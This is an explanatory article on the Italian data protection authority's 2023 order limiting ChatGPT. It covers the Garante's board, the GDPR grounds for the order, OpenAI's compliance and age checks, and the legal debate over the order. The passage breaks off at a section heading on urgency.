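# Italy's data protection authority and its 2023 order against ChatGPT

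## Who ordered the limit on ChatGPT, and on what legal grounds?

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT, the chatbot it had launched four months earlier. It restored access on 28 April after meeting a first set of demands. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

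The authority is also known as Garante Privacy, from *garante*, the Italian word for "guarantor". Article 2-bis of the Italian Privacy Code makes it the national supervisory authority for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Every EU country has at least one such authority. Italy's was the first to act against ChatGPT, with a short order signed by one person.

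### The board

The Garante's decisions are adopted by a board of four members (in Italian, *collegio*), which sits above an office of administrative staff. According to a dossier by the Italian Parliament, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members by limited vote for a non-renewable seven-year term. Under this system, each parliamentarian may vote for only one candidate, although there are two seats to fill. The members choose a president and a vice-president from among themselves, and the president's vote decides a tie.

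The board that dealt with ChatGPT took office on 29 July 2020, after Parliament elected its members on 14 July (University of Padua Human Rights Centre, *The Italian Data Protection Authority*). Its predecessor's term had run out more than a year earlier, in the summer of 2019. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, counts only four gaps of more than a year, including this one, across nine independent authorities since 2014. In the Senate, Agostino Ghiglia got 123 votes and Pasquale Stanzione 121; in the Chamber, Guido Scorza got 237 and Ginevra Cerrina Feroni 209. Senator Dario Parrini cited these numbers to argue for a three-fifths threshold, since none of the four had the support of even 40% of those entitled to vote (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione*). His point about legitimacy is fair, but the limited vote produces low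 shares by design, because two winners have to divide each chamber's votes between them.

All four trained in law. Stanzione, the president, was 77 at the time of the order and a career legal academic. He took his degree in Naples in 1968, and his three colleagues elected him unanimously at their first meeting, Blitz Quotidiano reported that day. Cerrina Feroni, the vice-president, is a full professor of European and comparative constitutional law in Florence, a lawyer and a newspaper columnist, according to *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Ghiglia is a former member of Parliament and former journalist. He was also a founder and director of companies in fields including training, consultancy and cryptocurrency until the day of his election to the authority, according to his biography in 5G Italy's *Agostino Ghiglia*. Scorza,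 a technology lawyer, founded the law firm E-Lex in 2011, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025), and had advised Italy's minister for innovation.

Three of the four members are still on the board. Scorza resigned in January 2026, and the attendance line of Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) lists only the other three. On 2 July 2026 Stanzione used his annual report to Parliament to call for the urgent election of a fourth member, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. The seat appears to have stayed empty since. In November, Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026) carried a social media post that lists the Garante among the bodies whose appointments have stalled, and no news of a successor had appeared by early December. The whole board's term ends on 29 July 2027.

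Rome prosecutors are investigating all four over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption, according to *Italy’s privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (Roberti and Jones, 2026), a Reuters report from January. The inquiry was still open in November 2026. Stanzione said he was "absolutely serene" about it, and Scorza denied any responsibility when he resigned, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*.

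### What the GDPR let the Garante do

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is already public. It includes names and e-mail addresses, but also a sentence about a mayor in a local newspaper, or what somebody types into a chatbot about a divorce. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting and storing to combining and erasing.

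ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict text using an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. A collection that large inevitably includes a great deal of information about people. OpenAI also used conversations with ChatGPT to train its models. The law therefore had to protect both ChatGPT's users and a much larger number of people who had never used it but whose names and activities appeared in the training text.

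The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For ChatGPT that was OpenAI. A controller needs a legal basis, meaning that at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 must apply:

- the person has consented
- the processing is necessary for a contract with that person
- a law obliges the controller to do it
- somebody's life or other vital interests depend on it
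- it serves a public task
- the controller, or a third party, has a legitimate interest in it.

A company that trains a chatbot has only three realistic legal bases for processing personal data: consent, contract and legitimate interest. It is nearly impossible to get consent from everyone who appears on the web. A contract can at best cover people who have signed up. Legitimate interest doesn't require consent, but the company has to weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned, who may object. The company, not the authority, also has to show whether a legal basis applies.

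Article 58 of the GDPR gives national authorities their powers, which range from warnings to fines. The relevant power here is in Article 58(2)(f), which lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Under a temporary limitation, the authority orders the controller to stop some or all processing during an investigation, and makes its final decision on any violation or fine later.

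The Garante could act against OpenAI, a San Francisco company, because the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and each national authority is competent on its own territory. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to one lead authority for cross-border processing, in the country of its main establishment. This is why Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles so many of the cases against large American technology firms. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so the Garante did not need anyone's permission, and the French or Spanish authority could have issued its own order for France or Spain. This changed on 15 February 2024, when the Irish commission became OpenAI's lead authority.

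The Garante had used its emergency powers against apps before the ChatGPT order. In January 2021, it ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of users in Italy whose age the company could not establish with certainty, after the death of a ten-year-old girl in Palermo that press reports linked to a challenge on the platform. In early February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it ordered the American developer of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, to stop processing the data of users in Italy because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Roberti and Jones rank the Garante among the EU's most proactive regulators on AI platforms, partly because of these two cases. Both centred on children, but with ChatGPT the Garante also questioned how OpenAI had obtained the material for its model.

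### The four grounds of Order 112

The order of 30 March, Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), is a series of one-sentence recitals. It opens with the "numerous media reports" on ChatGPT and refers to a check that the Garante had carried out. It then sets out four findings and lists five GDPR articles that OpenAI had breached (5, 6, 8, 13 and 25). Stanzione did not specify which finding corresponds to which article. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), a summary by two lawyers for the European Audiovisual Observatory, also lists the findings and articles separately. Most of the pairings are clear from what the articles cover, but they are an interpretation of the order.

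The Garante's finding that OpenAI gave no information at all to users, or to other people whose data it had collected, falls under Article 13. That article requires a controller that collects data from a person to tell that person, at the time, who it is, why it wants the data, on which legal basis, how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has. OpenAI did have a privacy policy online in March 2023, which Stanzione did not discuss, so the finding is best read as meaning that nothing OpenAI had published amounted to proper notice. Article 13 covers data that a controller gets from the person concerned. For data from elsewhere, such as text scraped from websites, the corresponding duty is in Article 14, which is missing from the order's list of articles even though the finding expressly extends to non-users. The general duty of transparency in Article 5 can cover this omission,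 but a more careful draft would have cited both Article 13 and Article 14.

The finding on legal basis was the most serious. Stanzione wrote that there was "no appropriate legal basis" for collecting personal data and processing them to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT, which concerns Article 6 and the principle of lawfulness in Article 5. The Garante emphasized this finding in its press release, which VareseNews (2023) reproduced, introducing the missing legal basis with "above all" and referring to the mass collection and storage of personal data. A company can write a missing privacy notice in a week, but if it had no legal basis, the collection was unlawful from the start, and a model trained on the data is already in use.

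The order gives remarkably little reasoning for so large a claim. Stanzione did not go through the six possible legal bases, mention the one OpenAI relied on, or distinguish web text from users' conversations, although the answer could well differ between them. This is defensible in an interim measure, particularly since the controller must show that it has a legal basis. But the order does not make clear whether the Garante thought that OpenAI had chosen the wrong basis or that no basis could ever fit. OpenAI could address the first problem, but the second would have left it no lawful way to train such a model on data about people in Italy.

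The Garante also found OpenAI's processing inaccurate, because the information ChatGPT provides "does not always correspond to the actual data". Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are not. A language model generates likely continuations of a text rather than looking people up in a register, so a question about a real person can produce a fluent biography with an invented job or conviction. Stanzione gave no example and no error rate. He also assumed that a sentence ChatGPT makes up about somebody counts as processing of that person's data. Lawyers could dispute this, but it probably does, since the definition of personal data has no exception for false information. This creates a problem for the whole industry, because no developer in 2023 could promise a model that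 never made a false statement about a person.

The last finding was that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over. According to the order, this exposed younger children to answers "totally unsuitable" for their level of development and self-awareness. Under Article 8, which covers children's data, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's agreement for children under 16, though a member state may lower that age to as little as 13. Italy chose 14, according to the Bosetti & Gatti edition of its Privacy Code. A 13-year-old in Italy could therefore meet OpenAI's terms and still be too young to consent under Italian law, a mismatch Stanzione did not mention.

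Article 8 is also an awkward fit because it applies only where the controller relies on consent, and the complaint about unsuitable answers concerns what a chatbot writes more than what its maker does with data. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, provides some of the legal grounds that Article 8 does not. It obliges a controller to build safeguards into a service from the outset, and a service that sets a minimum age but cannot enforce it fairly clearly lacks such a safeguard. Article 25 may also relate to the other findings, since it is broad enough to cover almost any design choice that leads to a breach.

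Stanzione also gave the missing age check, together with "all the infringements detected", as a reason for extending the limitation to the data of everyone in Italy. The logic resembles that of the TikTok case: if a company cannot tell its child users from its adult ones, it cannot carry out an order confined to children. The 2021 TikTok order, however, covered only users of uncertain age. The findings on legal basis and information, which concern adults as much as children, justify the wider scope of the ChatGPT order.

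### One signature

The Garante's four board members ordinarily decide together, but its president, Stanzione, adopted Order 112 alone under Article 5(8) of Regulation 1/2000, the authority's internal rules of organisation. That rule allows the president to act in the board's place when a matter is so urgent that the board cannot convene in time. The board must then ratify the measure at its first available meeting, within thirty days at the latest. Otherwise it loses its effect from the moment it was adopted.

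The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to offer any defence. Because it was based abroad, it had 60 days to challenge the order in court. Stanzione reminded OpenAI that ignoring the order could lead to the GDPR's highest tier of fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and to criminal penalties of three months to two years in prison under the Italian Privacy Code.

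The order gives no reason for its urgency beyond the findings themselves, a gap that Antonio (2023), a contributor to an Italian mailing list on internet policy, pointed out within three days. A likelier reason appears in the press release of 31 March, quoted in L'Indipendente's *Il Garante della Privacy dispone il blocco immediato di ChatGPT in Italia* (2023), which mentions that on 20 March ChatGPT had suffered a data leak involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Liguori and Foco name the leak, along with the media coverage, as a trigger for the Garante's investigation.

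Yet the order does not mention the leak. Stanzione cited only media reports in general, and his list of GDPR articles does not include 32 and 33, which cover security and breach notification. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought that a leak of Italians' chats was part of the legal case. The leak may well have been why the Garante acted that week, but the order legally depended on its four findings, all of which described how ChatGPT had worked since its launch in November 2022.

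### OpenAI leaves Italy

In Order 112, Stanzione ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of the data of people in Italy and left the company to work out how to comply. The order contains no instruction to take a website offline, though the Italian press called it a block, as *L'Indipendente* did in its headline. OpenAI cut off access for users in Italy on 31 March, the day after the order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company had stopped offering ChatGPT there, though he thought it was following all privacy laws.

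Blocking access from Italy seems to have been the only way OpenAI could comply overnight, because anyone there who typed a question into ChatGPT was handing over data for processing. But the block did less than the order required as written. The press release refers to Italian users, while the order covers all "data subjects established in the Italian territory", whether or not they used ChatGPT. If the training text included the name of a person in Turin, somebody in Paris could still ask the model about her. To comply fully, OpenAI would have had to find and remove everything about people in Italy from a trained model. No reliable technique for that existed, and the Garante seems not to have insisted on it.

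According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI e-mailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and the board spoke with the company's top managers by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI said it was willing to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. All four board members had therefore heard from the company before they ratified their president's order on 8 April, by which time ChatGPT had been unavailable in Italy for a week. Three days later, the board offered to suspend the limitation if OpenAI met the first seven of nine demands by the end of the month.

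## What did OpenAI have to change before ChatGPT could return?

The board made its offer in Order 114 on 11 April 2023, after a week of exchanges with OpenAI. On 4 April, the day after the company's e-mail, the Garante sent it questions about how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13 and the leak of 20 March. Altman joined the video meeting on 5 April, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and OpenAI promised to be more open about its use of data and to check users' ages. OpenAI then sent its two letters. AGI (2023) reported that the board held an extraordinary session on Saturday 8 April to start examining them and planned to continue the following Tuesday.

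At a hearing a year later, OpenAI described this period as a collaboration that had led to a letter of commitments and then to Order 114, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine. Some of the demands therefore probably began as OpenAI's own offers, which would help explain how it could respond to the first seven within 17 days.

### The nine demands

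The board issued Order 114 under Article 58(2)(d) GDPR, which lets an authority order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law in a specified way and by a specified date. The demands were therefore binding orders as well as conditions for ChatGPT's return. The limitation would be suspended without another vote as soon as OpenAI met the first seven demands. OpenAI had wanted the board to revoke the limitation, but a suspension left the board free to act again, urgently if necessary, if the measures proved inadequate.

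OpenAI reported on the first seven demands in a letter of 28 April, and on the other two between May and September:

| Demand | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trains on their data and what rights they have | 30 April | Added information on training to its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to its use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put a form online for people in Europe, alongside an e-mail address |
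| 3. Give them a tool to have false personal data in ChatGPT's output corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | Took requests by form or e-mail and said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they sign up, and existing users when they first return | 30 April | Put links on its home, log-in and sign-up pages and in a window for existing users |
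| 5. Drop contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by stated age | 30 April | Refused under-13s but admitted users aged 13 to 17 who declared parental consent |
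| 8. Submit a plan for age verification, and start carrying it out by 30 September | 31 May | Sent five options on 31 May and chose the firm Yoti on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and notices, which the Garante had not agreed |

ChatGPT could return before the last two deadlines. The Garante could still fine OpenAI for missing them, but it had given up much of its leverage by letting the service reopen first.

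### Why contract was a poor fit

In Order 112, Stanzione had left open whether OpenAI had picked the wrong legal basis for training or whether no legal basis could justify it. The board settled this for users' data in Order 114, allowing OpenAI to train on that data if it removed every reference to contract as a legal basis and relied on consent or legitimate interest instead.

Contract, as a legal basis, covers only processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, interprets this strictly. Under its 2019 guidelines, a controller has to show that a contract exists, that it is valid under national law and that the processing is objectively necessary to perform it. If a woman in Bologna asks ChatGPT to translate a letter from her landlord, OpenAI has to process the letter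 to translate it, so contract covers that processing. But OpenAI doesn't have to keep the letter and train a later model on it, because she would get the same translation without that.

OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to opt out of training since ChatGPT's launch by writing to its support team, and since February 2023 through an online form. If ChatGPT can serve people who opt out, training on their conversations can hardly be necessary to provide it. Under the EDPB guidelines, improving a service is generally not a reason to rely on contract, even if the improvement benefits everybody. Relying on contract is also a problem for the landlord's personal data in the letter, because he has no contract with OpenAI.

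OpenAI later maintained that it had never relied on contract for training, only for running ChatGPT, and that its privacy policy of 14 March 2023 already gave legitimate interest as the legal basis for developing its services. The Garante called the mention of both bases in OpenAI's letter of 6 April confused. If OpenAI is right, this demand required little more than some redrafting. Whether OpenAI had settled on a basis in time became an issue in the 2024 decision.

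### Consent or legitimate interest

If OpenAI had relied on consent, it could have trained only on the conversations of people who had actively agreed. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give, so a pre-ticked box or a line in the terms of service is not enough. Requiring users to consent before they could use ChatGPT would also have been legally risky, because training on their conversations isn't needed to answer their questions. For children under 14 in Italy, a parent would have had to agree, and OpenAI would have had to make reasonable efforts to verify this.

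Under legitimate interest, OpenAI may train on a conversation without first getting consent, unless the user objects. Its interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. OpenAI must also tell users which interest it is pursuing. OpenAI said that it separated conversations from accounts and filtered out identifying details before training, which counts in its favour. But people type things into a chatbot that they would tell few others, and most of them probably never expected a company to train on the text.

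OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, which meant users could opt out but didn't have to opt in. Most people never change a default setting, so an opt-out leaves a company with far more conversations than an opt-in would. The choice also kept the training outside Article 8 of the GDPR, which covers children's consent. OpenAI kept contract as its basis for running the service.

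The board did not approve this choice in advance. In its press release *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante reserved its power to investigate whichever basis the company picked. Order 114 also does not mention Article 9, which bars the processing of data on matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation unless a separate exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Conversations with ChatGPT contain a lot of such data, so this omission seems to me the largest gap in the demand on legal basis.

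### Text from the web

The demand to change the legal basis covered only users' data, but most of ChatGPT's training data came from elsewhere. In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI had licensed the rest or produced it in-house. It used users' conversations later, to fine-tune its models.

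For people who appear in the web text, the board demanded a notice, a way to object and a way to have errors corrected or erased. It did not tell OpenAI which legal basis to use, perhaps because OpenAI could not plausibly rely on a contract with non-users, so the board did not need to rule that out. But under Article 21 GDPR, the general right to object exists only where the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task, and OpenAI has no public task. By demanding a way to object, the board seems to have assumed, without saying so, that legitimate interest was at least a possible basis for training on the web.

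These demands changed more for non-users than the legal-basis demand did for users. OpenAI acknowledged at the 2024 hearing that non-users had no way to opt out before the Garante intervened. The board had required tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI went further. Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (2023) lists an objection form that anyone in Europe could use, with or without an account. The new notice also addressed people outside Europe, though Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) points out that the notice described the right to object as available only in certain jurisdictions.

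An objection has a limited effect on a model that has already been trained. OpenAI explained at the hearing that when it grants a request for erasure, it stops ChatGPT from returning the information and filters it out of the training of future models. It did not offer to retrain the current model, so a person could have her name removed from ChatGPT's answers, but the model would still retain whatever it had learned from text about her.

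### Correcting false answers

The board had allowed erasure as a fallback because it anticipated that OpenAI might be unable to correct ChatGPT's output about people. OpenAI accepted erasure requests through the form or by e-mail, but said that correcting inaccuracies was technically impossible for the time being and that it was continuing its research.

By November 2023, OpenAI had a fuller answer to the problem of false information about people. Where possible, it would correct an error by training the model further, and where that failed, it would keep the person's information out of the output entirely. If ChatGPT invented a conviction for a town councillor in Bari, blocking answers about her would remove the conviction, but also her real record in office, which voters may have good reason to ask about. She would also have to discover the error first, and because the model generates each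 answer afresh, a stranger may see something that has never appeared in her own chats. A request form can help with a known falsehood, but it does very little to reduce the model's tendency to produce falsehoods.

### The age gate

The board set two age requirements. By 30 April, OpenAI had to add an age gate that excluded anyone who stated an age under 18. From 30 September, it had to start introducing age verification that excluded children under 13, as well as those aged 13 to 17 without a parent's consent. The April rule was cruder but stricter, since it excluded teenagers even if they had a parent's consent. The board probably reasoned that a stated age doesn't show whether a parent has consented, and that minors should stay out until OpenAI had a proper check.

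OpenAI built a different age check. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those under 13 could not create an account. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent or guardian consented. Existing users saw a welcome-back screen with a button to declare that they were over 18, or over 13 with consent. OpenAI thus let in the teenagers whom the board meant to admit from September, but it still relied on users' own statements about their age and parental consent.

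On 29 March 2023, a 15-year-old in Italy could sign up for ChatGPT without any age check. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI didn't ask whether she had it. On 10 April she could not use ChatGPT because OpenAI had blocked the whole country. On 29 April she could get in by entering her real date of birth and confirming that a parent had agreed, even if no parent had. Under the text of Order 114, OpenAI should have refused her access based on that date of birth.

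The Garante listed this gate among OpenAI's improvements and accepted it. I doubt that a gate at 18 would have protected many more children, since a 15-year-old who can falsely declare consent can also type a false year of birth. Still, it is odd that the board set a clear rule, then accepted a looser one within three weeks.

### The return on 28 April

OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after closing it and two days before the deadline. According to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023), a spokesperson said the company had "addressed or clarified" the Garante's issues, wording that avoids admitting any breach.

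The Garante explained the return in a statement the same day. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), it said that OpenAI had sent a letter describing its measures and had given more information to users and non-users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) quoted the Garante as also acknowledging "steps forward" in reconciling technology with people's rights.

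Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the Garante still wanted the age verification system and the information campaign. Its investigation also continued, alongside a new EDPB task force on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's return therefore did not legally settle the case, and the Garante could still punish OpenAI for what it had done before 30 March.

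### From Yoti to Persona

OpenAI met the 31 May deadline with a list of age verification options rather than a plan. It suggested a check by an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system (SPID), artificial intelligence, a credit card check combined with another method, or questions to confirm parental consent. It added that Europe had no agreed position on the subject. On 22 June the Garante replied that it was open to discussion, but that OpenAI had to choose one or more solutions itself by September. This follows from the GDPR's accountability principle, but it meant that the Garante required a system without saying in advance which one it would accept.

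On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI chose Yoti, a company that specialises in checking age and identity. Users would have three methods:

- the Yoti app, where they register an identity document and a photograph once and then scan a code on OpenAI's site
- an age estimate from a selfie, with a stated mean error of 1.79 years
- a scan of an identity document, which Yoti compares with a selfie.

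The selfie is the least intrusive of these methods for people who don't want to hand over a document, but its error matters because the rules change at 13 and 18. An average error would make a 12-year-old look nearly 14, and a 17-year-old nearly 19. A company can ask for a document whenever an estimate falls close to a limit, but then more adults have to show one. Even an accurate estimate of a child's age can't show that a parent has consented.

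OpenAI did put the system into use. In November 2023 it told the Garante that, after a short trial, it had changed the methods to a selfie, a document scan or a small temporary charge on a credit card in the user's name. Yoti would send OpenAI only a session number and the result. In *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, several Italians describe scanning their faces or documents with Yoti and being sent back to the start, though the check eventually worked for some. In an e-mail quoted in another undated thread, *Account disabled*, OpenAI tells a user that it has disabled their account because they did not verify their age within 60 days of signing up. Such a grace period is hard to reconcile with the board's aim of keeping young children out, because a 12-year-old with a false date of birth could use ChatGPT for two months before facing a real check.

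OpenAI has since replaced Yoti with another outside company, Persona. The change seems to have come between October 2025, when the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* still named Yoti, and February 2026, when Console & PC Gaming described checks by Persona and a 60-day limit in Italy. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says Persona may ask users in Italy for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Users who miss a deadline can lose access until they complete the check.

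ChatGPT also estimates age from behaviour. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that OpenAI began rolling out the feature in January 2026 and that the EU would follow within weeks. The system uses signals such as the topics people discuss and the times of day they are active, and it moves accounts that seem to belong to minors into a restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users who verify their age with Persona are exempt from prediction. Persona deletes their documents and selfies within seven days, but OpenAI may receive their date of birth, which is more than it said it would get from Yoti.

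To recover an account deactivated for missing the age verification deadline, users aged 13 to 17 now need a parent or guardian to complete the verification, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. In April 2023, a 15-year-old could declare her parents' consent with a click.

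## How did the board's members defend the order, and how strong are the objections?

The Garante and its supporters argued that existing law already covered AI, that Order 112 concerned data and did not halt a technology, that ChatGPT put children at risk, and that the matter was too urgent to wait for a full investigation. The board's members made some of these points in general terms, and jurists outside the authority supplied much of the detail. Critics mostly disputed the urgency and practicality of the order and objected to Italy acting alone.

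### What the members said

Stanzione made the argument about existing law long before ChatGPT, in his first interview as president in July 2020. He said that the GDPR could keep adapting to new technology because it relies more on principles than on detailed rules. SaronnoNews' *ChatGPT e privacy, chi è il Davide che ci sta difendendo da* (2023) reprinted the passage on 1 April 2023, the day after OpenAI blocked users in Italy. On this view, a company that collects names from the web has to follow the GDPR whether it is building a search engine or a chatbot.

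On 6 July 2023, Stanzione gave his annual speech to Parliament, published in *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale* ("The power of innovation and digital solitude") (Stanzione, 2023). The next day, Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, summarised the speech as saying that AI and the metaverse are great discoveries but can harm people's development and lead to alienation and self-destruction. This is a reason to regulate AI in general, but it does little to defend the four findings of Order 112.

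According to Razzante (2024), in *Il Garante*, Stanzione had told the Chamber of Deputies by July 2024 that the Garante would be the most coherent choice as Italy's authority for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Garante therefore had an institutional interest in showing that data protection law could govern AI. The argument may still be right, but this interest meant that Stanzione, as the Garante's president, was hardly a neutral judge of it.

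Ghiglia said the Garante would also review other companies' AI systems, a plan that Reuters' *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban* (2023) reported on 22 May, less than four weeks after ChatGPT's return. Competition Policy International's *Italian Regulator Probes Other AI Systems After ChatGPT Debacle* quotes him as announcing "a wide-scope review" of generative and machine-learning applications available online, with new investigations if necessary. He also said that the Garante was looking for three AI advisers because it needed people with a technical background. Seeking advisers was sensible, but it raises the question of how much technical advice Stanzione had when he signed the order in March.

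On 14 February, six weeks before the order, the news site Key4biz published Cerrina Feroni's (2023) article on AI and data protection, *Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali*, which described AI as an anthropological and philosophical challenge as well as a technical one. A search found no interviews or articles from April 2023 in which she or Scorza defended the order, but it may have missed some. The attendance line published by Garante Privacy confirms that both took part in the meeting that adopted Order 114.

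### Data or technology?

After the video meeting with OpenAI on 5 April, the Garante said that it had no intention of slowing the development of AI. Its first press release, as reprinted by VareseNews, had been blunter. It opened with "Stop a ChatGPT" until the chatbot complied with privacy rules.

Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, responded to the order by calling ChatGPT a "work tool" for young people, companies and start-ups. He hoped that they could use it again soon, because he thought Italy would otherwise fall behind other European countries. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) quotes his remarks from a Reuters report of 4 April. In Lombardy, regional councillors from the opposition Democratic Party filed a bill on regulating ChatGPT that ChatGPT had written, which proposed an observatory to oversee the chatbot. They also filed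 a second bill, which they had drafted with a professor's help. One of the councillors, Samuele Astuti, called this a "provocative" way to start a debate, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

On 5 April, the jurist Vitalba Azzollini gave the most direct reply to complaints like Salvini's. She wrote in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that the Garante had imposed no block, and that OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT running in Italy if it had excluded the data covered by the order. The text of Order 112 supports her. But she also thought OpenAI probably could not separate out those data. If so, the company could comply only by leaving Italy, and Salvini was right about the effect.

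The argument that the GDPR already covers AI is sound, because the regulation has no exemption for it. The lawyer Scudiero (2023) made this point on 1 April in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, an article in the newspaper *Il Foglio*, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Univr Magazine, published by the University of Verona, found it more puzzling that other EU countries had not followed Italy, since the Garante had "simply applied" the GDPR. It also called the four grounds well reasoned, but this is generous because each finding is only one sentence long. Even if the law clearly applied, the Garante still had to choose between a request for information, a warning and an immediate limitation.

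Carlo Blengino, a lawyer in Turin, questioned whether the law was adequate. On 2 April he agreed with a comparison to Silvio Berlusconi, whose commercial television channels clashed with Italian broadcasting law in the 1980s. In Blengino's view, Berlusconi had legitimately and effectively challenged a law that technology had overtaken. He suspected OpenAI of doing something similar by blocking a whole country in response to a badly drafted order. That may explain why the block was so complete, but a company's ability to embarrass a regulator is little evidence of whether the law is good.

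### Could OpenAI have obeyed?

Blengino's main practical objection was that the order did not specify which data or which processing OpenAI had to limit. If the training text included the archives of large American newspapers, OpenAI would have had to find everyone in those archives who lived in Italy, whatever their nationality, and shut off only their data. Blengino said he would not know how to do this and would have advised the company to block access from Italy, the only option short of closing ChatGPT worldwide.

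Azzollini argued that if OpenAI could not isolate the data of people in Italy for the Garante, it probably could not isolate an individual's data on request, and that this would itself breach the GDPR. Under Articles 15 to 22, people can ask a company for access to their data and, in many cases, for correction, erasure or a restriction on its use.

She had a point, but the two tasks differ greatly in scale. OpenAI could filter one person's details out of ChatGPT's answers because that person had supplied their name. It had no list of the roughly 59 million people living in Italy, and compiling one would have required collecting an enormous amount of additional personal data. Complying with the order was therefore harder than honoring any one person's rights.

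Both jurists also relied on recital 67 of the GDPR, which describes marking certain data and putting them beyond further use. In the English text, that recital concerns "restriction" of processing, a right individuals have under Article 18, not the "limitation" an authority can impose. The Italian text uses *limitazione* for both. Stanzione was using the authority's broader power, so the recital is a doubtful guide to what he wanted. Even so, a recipient should be able to tell from an order's text what it must stop doing, and on this point the text of Order 112 supports Blengino.

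### False statements as a privacy problem

Some computer scientists doubted that ChatGPT's false statements about people fell within the Garante's jurisdiction. Stefano Zacchiroli asked whether the authority could close a website full of nonsense about living people, or whether the site's owner would only risk a defamation suit. Borghi, a professor at the University of Turin, answered that the Garante had a role if producing the nonsense required processing the data of millions of unsuspecting citizens (Borghi, 2023).

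Guido Vetere, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that ChatGPT warned users it might be wrong, and suggested comparing it with satirical websites. The comparison is weak because readers of satire know the whole article is a joke, while ChatGPT users see true and false sentences in the same confident style. A warning can reduce the harm, but it doesn't help users identify which sentences about a person are false.

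Borghi went further and argued that the systematic production of false information "categorically" ruled out legitimate interest as a legal basis. He thought this, together with the lack of any other basis, made the violation serious enough to justify an emergency order. Azzollini also rejected legitimate interest because false output harms people, but she wrongly described it as requiring the company's interest to match theirs. The two interests may well conflict, and the test is to balance them. Inaccuracy weighs heavily in that balance but doesn't settle every case. The board evidently did not share Borghi's view, at least for users' data, since nine days later it allowed OpenAI to choose legitimate interest as the basis for training on that data.

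### Was it urgent?

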